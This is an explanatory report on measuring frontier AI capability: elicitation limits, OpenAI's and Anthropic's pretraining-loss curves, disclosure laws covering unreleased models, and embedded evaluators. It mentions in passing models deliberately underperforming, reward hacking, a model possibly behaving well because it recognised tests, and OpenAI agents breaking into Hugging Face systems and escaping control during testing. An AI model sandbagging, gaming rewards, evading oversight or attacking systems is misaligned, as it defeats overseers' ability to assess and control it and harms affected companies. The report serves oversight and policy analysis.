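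The index gap reflects only which model a paper tested, so the effect of weak elicitation comes on top of it. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the score was 35.2% or 62.7% depending on that setting. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments, so they can't say how many of those conclusions a better model would overturn.

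### Looking for a ceiling

A tester who wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous needs an upper bound on its abilities. One approach is to train the model further on the task before testing it, in case prompts alone don't bring out what it knows. ARC Prize's earlier contests show how much training can add. In 2024, entrants who let their systems keep training during the test reached 53.5% on the first version of the benchmark. In 2025, a team from Nvidia won the contest on the second version with a score of 24%, using similar methods, artificial puzzles and a model of only 4 billion parameters.

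If the trained model still fails, the tester can conclude that the task is beyond it only by assuming that nobody else will train it better. That assumption is more plausible for a model that stays on the developer's servers than for one that anyone can download and retrain for years. Training also has practical limits, since training on examples requires somebody who can already do the task, and training by trial and error requires the model to succeed at least a few times.

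Training can also give a model a new ability, so the result after training may overstate what the original model could do. ARC Prize tries to keep such gains out of its official scores because it wants to measure how models handle unfamiliar problems. A safety tester would include those gains if a criminal could do the same training.

The other approach is to add a safety margin to the measured score, to allow for better elicitation later. This assumes that future improvements won't exceed the margin, and past improvements are a poor guide to how large it should be. In July, better memory raised Sol's score by 25 points, nearly tripling it. A tester who added 25 points to Astra's 62.7% would have set a ceiling of 87.7%, but Astra reached 99.9%. Nearly tripling Astra's score instead would have given a ceiling of about 180%, which rules out nothing. A model may also underperform deliberately,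 in which case neither extra training nor a margin is sure to reveal its true ability.

### When scores run too high

Benchmark scores can also make a model look more useful than it is. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on. ARC Prize suspects this happened with earlier versions of its test. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's number-to-colour code, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. This suggests its training data included many ARC puzzles. Keeping the test games secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer can generate millions of similar ones.

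Even an accurate score on these games may not predict performance on other work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

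Naam bases his criticism on how AI performs when companies use it for their own research. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's reported figure upward to allow for vague instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert index scores into task lengths using METR's chart are about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

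The two kinds of estimate measure task length differently. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the task's area might be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures reflect experts' speed, the discrepancy could shrink to a factor of three or four. Naam knows about this difference and still considers the remaining gap significant, which seems fair.

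Employees also decide which tasks to give the AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers have been assigning harder and longer tasks, though success rates still generally rose in several difficulty categories. If people assign harder work as the models improve, success rates will understate the improvement.

Naam's figures measure how reliably AI handles everyday work, so they don't set an upper bound on what the same models could do with many attempts and a large budget. But a company gains from extra attempts only if it can tell which one worked. Lean checks proofs automatically. For a messy research task, an employee may have to check each result, which could take longer than the nine or 16 minutes the task would have taken.

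## OpenAI's pretraining-loss curve: what one internal number revealed

Testers measure a model's pretraining loss without tools or repeated attempts, so it doesn't depend on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC Prize's games heavily did. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, including one it had not released. He acknowledged in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

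### What log-perplexity measures

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. The model then learns to follow instructions and solve problems in later training, much of which is reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for success).

To measure a base model, a tester gives it text that it has not seen before and records p, the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the log-perplexity is:

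L = −(1/N) Σ log p

Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so L is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is e^L, or 2.15, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity "cross-entropy loss" or "loss".

Pachocki's essay gives rounded figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The more exact figures for later models come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The conversions assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

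| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a computer can store a token in fewer bits if the model gave it a high probability. Ideal compression would store 1,000 tokens of OpenAI's test text in 1,428 bits using GPT-3.5's predictions, 1,098 using GPT-6.2 Astra's and 1,056 using the unreleased model's.

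He thinks this number largely describes a remarkable range of abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing, and models with a loss below 0.8 became very good at cybersecurity and mathematics. But he stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So OpenAI can measure a base model's loss precisely without knowing what the finished model will be able to do. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, he said that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

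### How far ahead the unreleased model was

Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which plots OpenAI's figures against release dates and fits two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The chart shows the unreleased model, but the fit excludes it. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly four to ten times.

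The unreleased model's loss was 0.029 lower than that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released the same month. At the rate since February, that is a lead of:

0.029 ÷ 0.156 × 12 ≈ 2.2 months

METR's range for the speed-up gives a lead of 1.6 to 4 months. At the rate before February, the same improvement would have taken 16 months. If GPT-6.2 Astra lies on METR's line, the trend implies that OpenAI would release a base model as good as the hidden one in January 2027. On the same trend, its released models would reach 0.70 in about April.

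These are months of progress in predicting text, and the finished models could be closer together or further apart.

### Could the measurement have produced the break?

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

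A small sample matters less when comparing models, because every model predicts the same text. An unusually easy or difficult sample shifts all the scores in the same direction, so much of the error cancels out. A sample that favors the newer models would distort the comparison. OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on more code in the same style, their loss on this text could have fallen faster than their loss on other text.

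Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, pointed out that researchers commonly report perplexity on a single body of text that mixes different kinds of language. They built a benchmark that covers 546 domains. OpenAI could answer much of Ord's concern by publishing its curve for even three or four other kinds of text.

Another possible distortion comes from the tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokeniser needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code. An equally good model would then have a log-perplexity about 5% higher, because the tester divides the same total by fewer tokens. GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.96 under the new tokeniser, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a sizeable improvement, even though it looks like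 almost no progress next to 0.91.

Correcting for that would roughly double the early rate of progress and reduce the acceleration from seven times to about four. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026, since GPT-4o came out in 2024. A second change of tokeniser could explain a fall from 0.91 to 0.761 only if it split the same code into about 20% more tokens. That would be a strange choice, because processing more tokens takes more computing time.

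METR's use of release dates could also exaggerate the break. If OpenAI cut its release lag from six months to two between February and November, the models it released over those nine months would represent 13 months of training, and the true rate would be 0.108 a year, about five times the old one. If the tokeniser also had the effect described above, the acceleration would be less than threefold. That would still be a large change, and it assumes that both errors exaggerate the break.

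### Why progress sped up

According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. OpenAI also says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that public facts explain most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, close to when METR's line bends, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research arriving at once. gw guesses that the Navier–Stokes result in September came from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on it. That leaves five or six months after Spud, enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three or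 four months.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. The published numbers fit it fairly well. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.149, or about 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice METR's early rate and about a quarter of its later one, so the sudden improvement could be ordinary progress that OpenAI had accumulated but not yet used in a large model.

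If gw is right, the loss should start to fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of old ideas and spare computing power, whereas if AI is increasingly doing the research, the fast rate should continue or increase. The unreleased model shows no obvious slowdown, but it is only one data point. Outsiders could distinguish the explanations sooner if OpenAI published the training compute and completion date of each base model, because they could then see how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

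There is a similar disagreement about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. Naam reports that METR thought AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of it by October, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. These explanations are hard to separate because AI could make each experiment more productive and so lead a company to spend more on research.

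### What outsiders could have inferred beforehand

Outsiders had good reason to expect pretraining to improve again. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, attributed the pause in model growth to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000, and probably more, so OpenAI would have had to use around half its chips for three months. He and his colleagues expected GPT-6 to return to the earlier trend of growth in size.

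By September 2026 outsiders also knew about Spud and about an unreleased model that OpenAI called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could have predicted that the company's loss was falling and that its best base model was better than its best released one, but not by how much, because nobody outside OpenAI could run its unreleased base models on its private code.

Public capability scores would not have revealed a break of this size. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since the first reasoning models appeared. According to 机器之心, METR noted that the index had not accelerated nearly as much as the loss. In 2024, by contrast, the index started rising about twice as fast while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the faster rise to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, neither of which affects a base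 model's loss.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts that began in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 speed-up happened only at OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same gain from reinforcement learning arriving later. If so, an outsider who assumed that all developers speed up at the same time would have misjudged Anthropic's hidden progress in both periods.

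### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to a proposal in Pachocki's essay. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. He favours loss partly because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and because it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmarks do.

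Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that it doesn't measure what models learn in later training. 机器之心 reports that he compared the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
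| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

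The table also shows that loss is a poor predictor of the strength of OpenAI's unreleased model, for which Anthropic had no index score. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose by 39.4 points while loss fell by 0.115. At that rate, a further fall of 0.029 would add about ten points, but the rate from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra gives less than six. Both estimates attribute to lower loss some gains that came from later training, and the unreleased model may have had more or less of that training than GPT-6.2 Astra.

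Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how it ends pretraining, train the model on additional objectives, or test it on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would lose little by doing this. But to get a poor score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

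*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how pretraining loss can understate a model's capability. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one Z in the test text makes the loss infinite. An auditor would notice this immediately, but might have more trouble with a company that switched to an unusual tokeniser or stopped training its models to predict the next token. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training code and data, and briefly retrain a suspicious model to recover what the developer had obscured. They still support limiting perplexity, although they prefer other ways of slowing AI development.

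A low loss on text the model has never seen is hard to fake, so it gives a lower bound on how well the model predicts that kind of text. Loss gives no upper bound, because the developer may have deliberately made it high.

The third problem, Kaplan thinks, is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what people want. He compared four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. The larger the base model, the lower its score for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But he accepts that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better because it recognised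 that it was being tested.

Kaplan also concedes Pachocki's point that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. He answers that the models doing the monitoring can improve as well.

He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of finished models. These include a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research and how much people remain involved. He also wants embedded outside evaluators to test unreleased models, and a delay of some days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a cap on loss would come too late to prevent this, and the additional measures would matter more.

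### Anthropic's hidden models and their compute

Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. He said the November model, which had the lowest loss, was the strongest Anthropic was using internally. It scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

At the earlier trend of 29 points a year, that 6.9-point gap equals about 12 weeks of progress, four times the lead that dprkay measured for the summer models. If the trend had continued to late November, a new model would have been five points ahead of Opus 5.5, but this one was 8.9 points ahead. The larger gap gives some support to the people who had told Axios ten days earlier that unreleased models were far more capable. Kaplan's statement also provides a rare upper bound. If it is correct, Anthropic was not using a stronger model on 4 December,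 although it could have been training one.

The August model illustrates Kaplan's first objection. Its loss was 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's 0.237, but it scored 3.6 points lower on the index. An outsider who saw only the losses would have thought the two models were practically equal.

Anthropic also revealed that it had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often much less, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. The upper bound calculated earlier for one training run at the Colossus 2 data centre was 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, at least 250 times as much. An outsider who applied such a bound to Claude would have been correct but learned very little about how much compute Anthropic used. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, because better methods now contribute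 more than larger runs do. Companies would still need computing power for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning.

### Why the two curves cannot share a chart

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) cites Kaplan's explanation that readers can compare only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a lower loss on Anthropic's chart (0.313) than GPT-6.2 Astra has on OpenAI's (0.761), but Claude 1 was not the better model.

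Units alone can greatly change a loss figure. If an average token has four characters, a loss of 0.761 per token equals about 0.19 per character. The text matters too, since repetitive code is easier to predict than conversation. Microsoft's head of AI likewise said that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

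Changing the units rescales a curve but doesn't change the ratio between its early and late slopes. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. By November its best internal model had reached 0.225, a rate of 0.043 a year. On this rough calculation, Anthropic's rate of progress in pretraining about doubled, while OpenAI's increased sevenfold. The comparison is uneven because it includes an unreleased Anthropic model, but METR excluded OpenAI's. The ratio also depends on the test text. If both companies improved faster at code than at ordinary prose in 2026, the one that tested only on code would appear to have accelerated more.

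Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all the leading companies. The comparison would have to use loss per character instead of per token, and text that none of the companies had trained on. Until such a comparison exists, the curves can't show which company has the best base model.

### Other traces of OpenAI's unreleased models

OpenAI had already revealed that it had a strong unreleased model when, in October, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts that such a model had produced. Pachocki's essay connects this kind of work to a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and after it upgraded to a model at that loss, solutions to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another, according to Free Press Journal.

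GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, so gw's guess that it shares a base with the model behind the September result is reasonable. If it does, OpenAI had the base model by 8 September and didn't release anything built on it until November, at least seven weeks later. The manuscripts would then be evidence about a model that the public can now partly use, not about the newer model, whose loss is 0.732.

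The correct proofs among them set a lower bound on what OpenAI can do in mathematics with that model, its computing budget and its staff. They don't show how reliable the model is, because that depends on how many problems it attempted. For example, 722 correct proofs would be a success rate of 72% if it tried 1,000 problems and 0.7% if it tried 100,000, though the hardest theorem it proved would be equally impressive in both cases.

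In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI acknowledged that they included an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so such a model existed more than a month before GPT-6 Astra came out. The incident gives a lower bound on what the models could do together, but not on what the unreleased one could have done alone, and it doesn't show how much better than Sol that model was.

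OpenAI chose which proofs to publish and when to publish its loss curve, but it didn't choose to have its models attack another company. Incidents are therefore less likely than announcements to give a flattering picture. They also depend on luck, so outsiders would learn almost nothing about what a developer had built from a year without one.

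## What disclosure laws require about unreleased models

Disclosure laws can require developers to report on a schedule, so outsiders don't have to wait for an incident or an announcement. California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, covers models a company uses internally as well as those it releases. But developers send their reports on internal use to a state office in confidence, so the public never sees them.

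### What California makes public

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless that party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. By the time it deploys a model, the developer must publish a transparency report that gives the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card with this information is enough. The law encourages developers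 to disclose more but doesn't require benchmark scores, model size or training compute.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

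The law does not require a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. By its definition, Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview when it gave partners access, but staff use of Model 2 would not count as deployment.

Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They have to follow it, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The public can read the rules a developer has set for its unreleased models, but those rules don't show which models exist or how capable they are.

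Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

### What only the state sees

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it gives the office in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised information about safety incidents every year, but it does not have to publish a similar report on internal use.

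Legislators had considered requiring more public disclosure. Stanford Law School's (2025) outline of the August 2025 draft lists a provision called "Internal use assessment publication". According to a California Legislature analysis, later amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

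Even a quarterly report can be well out of date. A developer improving by 29 points a year on Anthropic's capability index gains about seven points in three months, nearly five times Model 2's lead over Mythos 5.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage counts as critical only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception materially raised catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports.

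Employees can tell the state what a summary leaves out. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. In court, the employee need only show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

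This protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors from its coverage. The act doesn't protect anyone for talking to a journalist. A large release gap also isn't in itself a danger or a violation that an employee could report.

The compute threshold could exclude many strong models. Anthropic has said it used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. If that figure includes all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the law counts, those models aren't frontier models under SB 53, however capable they are. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition.

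### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and developers can sign a code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories must give regulators a detailed report on a high-risk model when they place it on the market, and update the report if the model's capabilities change materially. They must also report serious incidents, even those involving models they never release.

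It is less clear whether the AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses. The Act's scope provision mentions general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market, which seems to exclude internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that other provisions cover most such models. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Under one of its recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the main text), a model built into such a system should count as placed on the market. Developers usually connect internal models to tools and company data, which makes the models part of a system. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think this exemption applies to work on commercial AI.

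They also write that for purely internal models, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes, because the detailed reports are due only when a company places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital, since if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed reports should be due as well. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU laws but create no duties on their own, so a regulator or court would have to settle the question.

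New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 on internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of SB 53's 15 days and requires large developers to register with the state, but it has no whistleblower protections. It covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Because these audits aren't tied to releases, they could reveal problems with a model that is never released.

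| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | Unreleased models covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, transparency report | Release to third parties | Public | By the time of release | No |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | Assessment of risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Yes |
| EU code, model report | Placing a model on the market | EU regulators | At that point, then after material changes | Disputed |
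| RAISE Act, internal-use summary | Assessment of risk from internal use | New York regulators | Every three months | Yes |
| SB 315, audit | The calendar | Independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | If the audit's scope includes them |

### Why regulators may not know what to ask for

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these rules. The first is unclear scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act expect a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Regulators could base the rule on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work, but they would have to depend on the developer's description. A threshold based on the total computing used to run the model would be easier to check, but might miss a dangerous model that needs little computing.

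Internal models also change between reports. A company might assess a model in January, then train it on company code and give it new tools in February. By March the model could be much more capable, even if the company considered each change too small to report.

The third gap is that a regulator normally has to establish that a law applies to a company before it can demand documents and check compliance. For a model that never leaves the company, establishing this requires facts the regulator can't yet demand, such as the model's training compute and uses.

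Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from developers, but the department would first have to know that a developer had a model worth asking about. The bill also bans deploying a model without complying, but only once the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful model internally for years without anyone asking to see it.

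New York's register lists developers but not their models, so regulators may not know which models to ask about. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments without being asked. The state still receives only the developer's account, without the underlying test data, and the law provides no independent way to verify it.

The circular problem is worst for a company regulators have never heard of. They all know about OpenAI and Anthropic, so with those companies the difficulty is knowing which questions to ask and getting full answers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law rather than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas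 with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state is right, a regulator can struggle to get information even when it has the legal power to demand it and knows whom to ask. The complaint also mentions OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control days later, from Hugging Face. A duty to report wouldn't have helped before then, because OpenAI didn't yet know what had happened.

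### What developers could disclose

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't specify what a summary of internal risks should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The paper includes models that customers can also use, if the developer relies on them for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data. Kwon and Casper, like Stix and colleagues, leave such models out.

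Some of the questions would produce numbers that outsiders could use. Developers would report how internal models score on tests of coding and AI research, what share of their internal computing goes to running them, and whether they work unsupervised for minutes, hours or days. Charnock and colleagues accept that answering everything would be costly, so they give priority to four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor, and how would it respond?
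- Broadly, how do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

Only the second concerns the release gap, and a developer could satisfy it with words alone. Anthropic's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5 might have been enough.

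Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a developer has and how long each has been running, but gave these questions lower priority. That makes sense for judging safety, but the answers would be among the most useful facts a developer could give someone estimating the typical release lag.

They recommend reporting every 90 days or whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a card covers a particular release and may omit other internal work. The public would get a high-level version, with some redactions, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. A developer could tell regulators immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones and publish that information after a short delay.

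A company that has to publish whatever it finds may avoid looking closely at its own practices, a drawback METR has pointed out. Confidential review reduces this problem but makes it harder for others to check the result. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a developer's report, but think the incentive to mislead is weak because regulators could later use the written record against the company. That may be too optimistic, since the record helps only if somebody eventually discovers the truth, and California's maximum penalty per violation is small for these companies.

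### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators often used to test only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that this could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

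Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly, while a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

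Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and its own. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

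The value of these terms depends on how Anthropic uses them. Its cuts to METR's November report show that a right to publish conclusions doesn't guarantee that readers can check them.

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

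Apollo will have access to some unreleased models, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can limit how much evidence Apollo publishes. OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, though it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

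Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since employees can normally talk to their colleagues without prior approval. However, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo has the important right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will have some chance of telling whether it found nothing or couldn't look.

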